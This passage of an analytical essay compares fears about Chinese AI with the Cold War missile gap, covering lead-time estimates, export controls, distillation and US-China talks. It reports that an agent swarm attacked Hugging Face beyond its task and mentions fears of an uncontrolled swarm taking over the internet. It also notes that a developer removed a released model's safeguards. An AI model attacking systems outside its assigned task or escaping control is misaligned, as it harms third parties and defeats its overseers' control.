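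Suppose the best estimate of the lead over a rival's AI is 6 months, and the planner requires a lead of 3 months even in the worst case. If the estimate has an error of 1 month, the worst-case lead is 4.7 months, and the planner can leave things as they are. If the error is 4 months, the worst-case lead is 0.9 months, so the planner reports a gap of 2.1 months and asks for something to close it.

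Rearranging the formula shows that the planner needs an estimated lead of 3 + 1.28s. A stricter planner replaces 1.28 with 2.33 to plan for the worst one-in-a-hundred case, or with 3.09 for the worst one in a thousand.

| Error in the estimate (s) | Worst one-in-ten lead, if the estimate is 6 | Estimated lead needed, one in ten | One in a hundred | One in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
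| 2 months | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 4 months | 0.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 15.4 |

An error of 4 months is on the high side but not absurd, because the published measurements differ by up to five months and leave out unreleased models.

The planner then has to work out how the country could gain the 2.1 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. At that rate, America would need 23 to 50 per cent more computing power to gain a further 2.1 months if China's stood still. The essay seems to overstate the lead that computing power gives, because the measured lead is closer to half a year. If a tenfold advantage gives only 6 months, America would need more than twice its current computing power to gain another 2.1 months.

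A planner can also improve the ratio by cutting the rival's supply. Eisenhower could not stop the Soviet Union from making missiles, but American companies design the most capable AI chips and the US government restricts their sale to China. Worst-case planning about AI can therefore lead to demands for export controls as well as data centres.

Uncertainty about rival AI can also lead to demands that nobody slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he said democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over authoritarian countries. If the planner in the example keeps 3 months in reserve, an error of 1 month leaves 1.7 months for slowing down, and an error of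 4 months leaves none.

If two countries each insist on being three months ahead of the other in AI, they cannot both succeed. Knowing exactly what the other has would not solve this, and the race settles only if one side accepts second place. Nuclear planners had an easier problem, since the United States and the Soviet Union could both have enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

Astral Codex Ten holds that China expects to need ten years to catch up with the United States in chips, will accept models one or two years behind in the meantime, and hopes to gain more by putting AI into factories and weapons sooner. That would make the two countries' aims compatible for a while. But Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that Beijing was defending its fast pace.

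### If losing is irreversible

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some officials in the Biden administration came to believe after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most intellectual work, was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. A planner who believes this has little reason to stop at the worst one-in-ten case. To cover the worst one-in-a-hundred case, with an error of 4 months, the planner needs an estimated lead of just over a year, twice the lead in the example.

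The belief that a country can never catch up once it falls behind also removes the value of waiting, because an option to build later would then offer no protection. McNamara's spare capacity in the Minuteman factories was a useful hedge only because the United States could make up for a late start.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the assumption, arguing that AI has no finish line and that competitors can and will replicate any breakthrough. Even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks the answer depends on whether AI will be a "super weapon" that eclipses nuclear arms and whether the rivalry resembles the Second World War or the Cold War. He doubts that coming second, or even fourth, in nuclear weapons mattered as much in the Cold War as it would have in the Second World War.

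The nuclear precedent is suggestive at best for AI, because bombs did not help design better bombs. Amodei writes that AI systems across the industry are starting to help build their successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow by itself, although the lags measured since 2023 show no such growth.

Moving fast could also cause an irreversible loss. Amodei's case for slowing down rests partly on a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though this was not part of their task. He fears that a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Spare missiles in silos might have been harmless, but if he is right, extra months of lead are dangerous. If too large a lead is as dangerous as too small a one, uncertainty no longer raises the requirement.

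Bauschard (2026) uses this point against Amodei in *The Race to What?*. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei can reply that this is why he wants both a lead and a slower pace, but those two aims conflict whenever the lead is short or uncertain.

### What Americans have asked for

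A proper requirement states a task, an estimate of the rival and an amount. American statements about the AI race rarely contain all three.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. Transformer reports that the commission called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The spending target is a multiple of past American spending and isn't tied to any particular Chinese strength, so there is no clear basis for raising or lowering it in response to developments in China. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

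In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its measures included removing regulations, speeding up the building of AI infrastructure and buying more AI for the government, especially for defence. The plan attached no figure to that goal, and dominance has no upper limit. The Cipher Brief dates the Pentagon's own AI strategy to 9 January 2026, more than two months before the intelligence agencies published that year's assessment, which described China as the most capable competitor. In the 1950s, by contrast, the agencies tried to finish their estimates before the budget. Pentagon planners may have had secret or earlier assessments.

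The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which argues that if Washington tightens chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories distilling American models, it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic put the lead at the time at several months at least and called such estimates uncertain. It wanted a bigger lead because it expected that in a close race companies would feel pressed to release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thought China would be more likely to engage on safety with a country well ahead of it.

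These reasons favour a longer lead but do not establish either 12 or 24 months as the right length. Anthropic presented the range as what the United States could achieve. The Gaither panel's 600 missiles also began as an estimate of what the country could build, and became a requirement within months. The same could happen to Anthropic's figure if officials began to quote it as the lead the country must have.

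| Who asked | What they wanted | How much |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | More Pentagon spending on AI | Five times as much |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance through wide use of American technology | No figure |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | A lead in frontier models by 2028 | 12 to 24 months |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A lead for democracies over autocracies | "As large as possible" |
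| President Trump, September 2026 | To stay ahead, with no slowdown | No figure |

The last two rows come from the dispute that followed Amodei's essay. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). The two men disagreed about pace, but both assumed that the country must not lose its lead, and neither said how small a lead would be too small.

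Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, that tighter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that "get ahead first" could be used indefinitely to argue against any limit on the speed of development.

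People have also used the goal of winning the AI race to justify opposite policies. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the need to win when he defended selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic says America wins by keeping the best chips from China. The goal can't settle whether to sell chips until someone defines winning.

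### The case for the comparison with the missile gap

Several writers have compared the fear of Chinese AI with the missile gap. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did so in 2022, when some people in Washington were already warning of an "AI gap". In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who say China will win if the United States slows down are misjudging Beijing's capabilities. An October 2026 essay in *Foreign Policy*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarises in Russian, begins with the 1957 forecast of 500 Soviet missiles.

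The best support for the comparison lies in how people reason from resources to results. In the 1950s analysts took factory floor space as a guide to how many bombers Moscow would build. Qian finds the same step in common arguments about China:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
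- Well-known researchers have gone home to Chinese companies. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
- The Chinese state collects data on a vast scale. But developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, where Chinese makes up about 1.1 per cent of the content.

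She complains generally that people mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative. The agencies made a similar mistake in 1957, when they tested whether the Soviet economy could afford 500 missiles and ended up forecasting that many.

The comparison also fits the evidence on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This is some of the strongest evidence against a coming Chinese lead, though Anthropic campaigns for tougher export controls. Anthropic replies that the gap persists only because of the controls, and that smuggling and rented data centres could still close it.

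Critics also argue that China is not in the race to build AGI that Americans fear. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to do. This resembles the missile gap, when Khrushchev boasted of mass production while Soviet engineers waited for a better missile.

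The parallel with the missile gap holds only as long as China's intentions do not change. Soviet leaders chose not to deploy their first ICBM in large numbers, but later built more than a thousand of its successors. China's latest five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI, and several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build it. Chips and data centres acquired for ordinary commercial purposes would be equally useful in a later race.

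The *Foreign Policy* essay accepts that American models are a few months ahead, but says that Washington is measuring the wrong thing, because Beijing judges success by how widely people and factories use AI. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than the rest of the world combined. The Chinese government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

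If the use of AI matters more than the quality of models, requiring a longer lead in quality would build the wrong kind of strength, as air defences against bombers did once Moscow had turned to missiles. But the essay's evidence consists largely of inputs and targets. A robot count does not show how much work AI does, and according to Minval's summary, nobody quite knows what the 70 per cent would measure. A "diffusion gap" based on such figures could be as unreliable as the missile gap.

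### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies were forecasting a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. Today, anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese AI models, so officials who worry about being overtaken face a competitor that exists and is close. The missile gap is therefore a good argument against claims that China is far ahead or certain to win, but a weak one against the claim that the American lead is short.

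People who reject the race argument emphasize different things about the US lead. The Asia Society analysis and The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* both put the lead at two to three months, down from a year or more, and use the figure to argue that chip controls are failing and that Washington should stop planning for a decisive race. Qian instead stresses that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models lagging. Both points can be true, but a short lead undermines the reassurance that people usually take from the missile gap story.

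The absolute ability of rival models may matter more than the size of the lead. Tarun Chhabra, of Anthropic, said on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that even if the gap stayed at six to nine months, Chinese models would become a concern once they passed certain thresholds of ability. Nuclear planners faced a similar problem, since a few dozen Soviet missiles could threaten the largest American cities no matter how many missiles the United States had. But this argument supports defences, such as faster repair of software flaws, more directly than it supports a longer lead, because a rival model that can break into hospitals can do so whichever country has the better model.

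Software also spreads in ways that missiles could not. KPBS reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said that many companies use the technique, known as distillation. If the agencies are right, each American advance also improves Chinese models, and extra spending produces a smaller lead than a planner would calculate from computing power alone. This may be one reason a tenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only months.

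Copying also weakens the idea that one country holds a lead over another. In August, Z.ai, which Minval calls Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's cyber capabilities. After the release, developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times from one site and made about 80 modified versions in little over a month. Within days, one developer had removed the built-in safeguards. Nobody can recall those copies, and a planner who considers only Beijing will overlook most of the people who hold them.

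Estimates of a rival's AI can also be too low, unlike those behind the missile gap. *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* (The Diplomat, 2023) called the "AI race" story wrong. It described Chinese work on language models as half-hearted, partly because activity had died down in 2022, and concluded that Beijing did not see the technology as transformative. It was right that China would not leap ahead. But within two years DeepSeek had released a model close to OpenAI's best, and by September 2026 Chinese officials were calling AI the core engine of a new technological revolution. The article inferred long-term intentions from a short lull, much as American analysts did when Soviet silo construction paused between 1963 and 1965.

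The two cases also differ in funding. The Air Force needed a large Soviet threat to persuade Congress to pay for its missiles, whereas American AI companies compete for customers and investors and would be building data centres even if China had no AI industry. Asia Society argues that belief in a decisive race drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment as well as government policy, but it is hard to say how much of that investment depends on the belief. The effect on policy is clearer, because lawmakers have cited China as a reason not to pause AI development. Senator Mike Rounds told a hearing in 2023 that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead".

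### Who gains from the fear

In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI war". Transformer traces such appeals back for years. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

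Anthropic's position is different, but the company still has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would suit the leader, and tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine, but he argues that companies in this position should not decide the pace for everyone.

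Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes much further and calls the China threat nothing more than a performance by technology executives and officials. This is overstated, because testers with no commercial interest have found that some Chinese models can do damage. Transformer also accepts in its own investigation that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger.

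Interests also point in too many directions to explain what people say. Nvidia sells chips and opposes the controls that Anthropic wants, yet both appeal to American leadership. The foundation that Transformer discloses as its main funder also funded the think tanks RAND and CSET, which appear to have shaped the Biden administration's containment policy. Chinese critics have interests as well. The state-backed *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and China would benefit if Washington dropped the controls he defended.

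The missile gap suggests that a forecaster's response to evidence is a better test than its motive. The Air Force deserved suspicion because it raised its forecast for 1963 after a long search had found no launch sites. An AI company would deserve the same suspicion if it kept announcing a narrowing lead while independent tests showed a steady or growing one. The companies' estimates of the lead pass this test for now, but there is no such check on their claims about what would follow from losing it.

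In one respect officials are in a worse position than in 1960, because much of what they know about unreleased American models, and about Chinese attempts to copy them, comes from the companies that are asking for protection. In 1960 the Air Force did not own the missile factories, and the CIA could contradict it with its own evidence.

### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

The Bulletin article recommended collecting more intelligence about rivals and judging it without alarm. In the lead-time example, cutting the error from 4 months to 2.3 would close the gap without new data centres or controls. Better evidence could reduce the shortfall even if it brought bad news. If it put the lead at 4 months with an error of 1 month, the worst one-in-ten case would be a lead of 2.7 months, and the planner would be short by 0.3 months instead of 2.1.

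Some of this work is inexpensive, since the US government could test every important open-weight model soon after its release and publish the results. This opportunity may not last, because Chinese laboratories seem, according to Anthropic, to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. If they all did so, outsiders would lose evidence comparable to satellite photographs of launch sites, and their estimates would become less accurate even if the true gap stayed the same.

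Evidence about military uses of AI will remain poor and easy to distort. The Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match abilities that don't exist. Khrushchev bluffed about Soviet missiles in the same way. It is much easier to bluff with a parade of supposedly autonomous drones than with a published model.

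Export controls can make intelligence less accurate. In written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2025, Chhabra said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Controls probably lengthen the lead, but they also push Chinese buyers towards smugglers and rented machines abroad, which are harder to count. If controls raised the estimated lead in the example from 6 months to 8 and the error from 4 months to 6, the worst one-in-ten case would fall from 0.9 months to 0.3. A government that looked only at the worst case would conclude that it needed tighter controls.

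Shared testing could help more, depending on what the two sides share. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Evaluators inside American companies would tell Washington what its own industry has, but nothing about Chinese laboratories unless Beijing agreed to the same. Amodei puts agreement with authoritarian governments last among his steps because checking compliance would be so difficult. The arms agreements of 1972 avoided this problem because satellites could count launchers without anyone needing permission to enter a base.

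The two governments have started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

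A warning channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, but neither side would learn from it how good the other's models are. Exchanging testing methods would help a little, because analysts could compare results more easily if both countries measured the same things, but the countries would still not be exchanging the results.

Anthropic argues that talks have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. That may be true of bargaining power, but if Washington waits for a lead it considers safe, and uncertainty keeps raising the lead it requires, it will postpone the contacts that might reduce the uncertainty. Transformer reports a related problem in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American plan, about a race for dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety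 rules.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.
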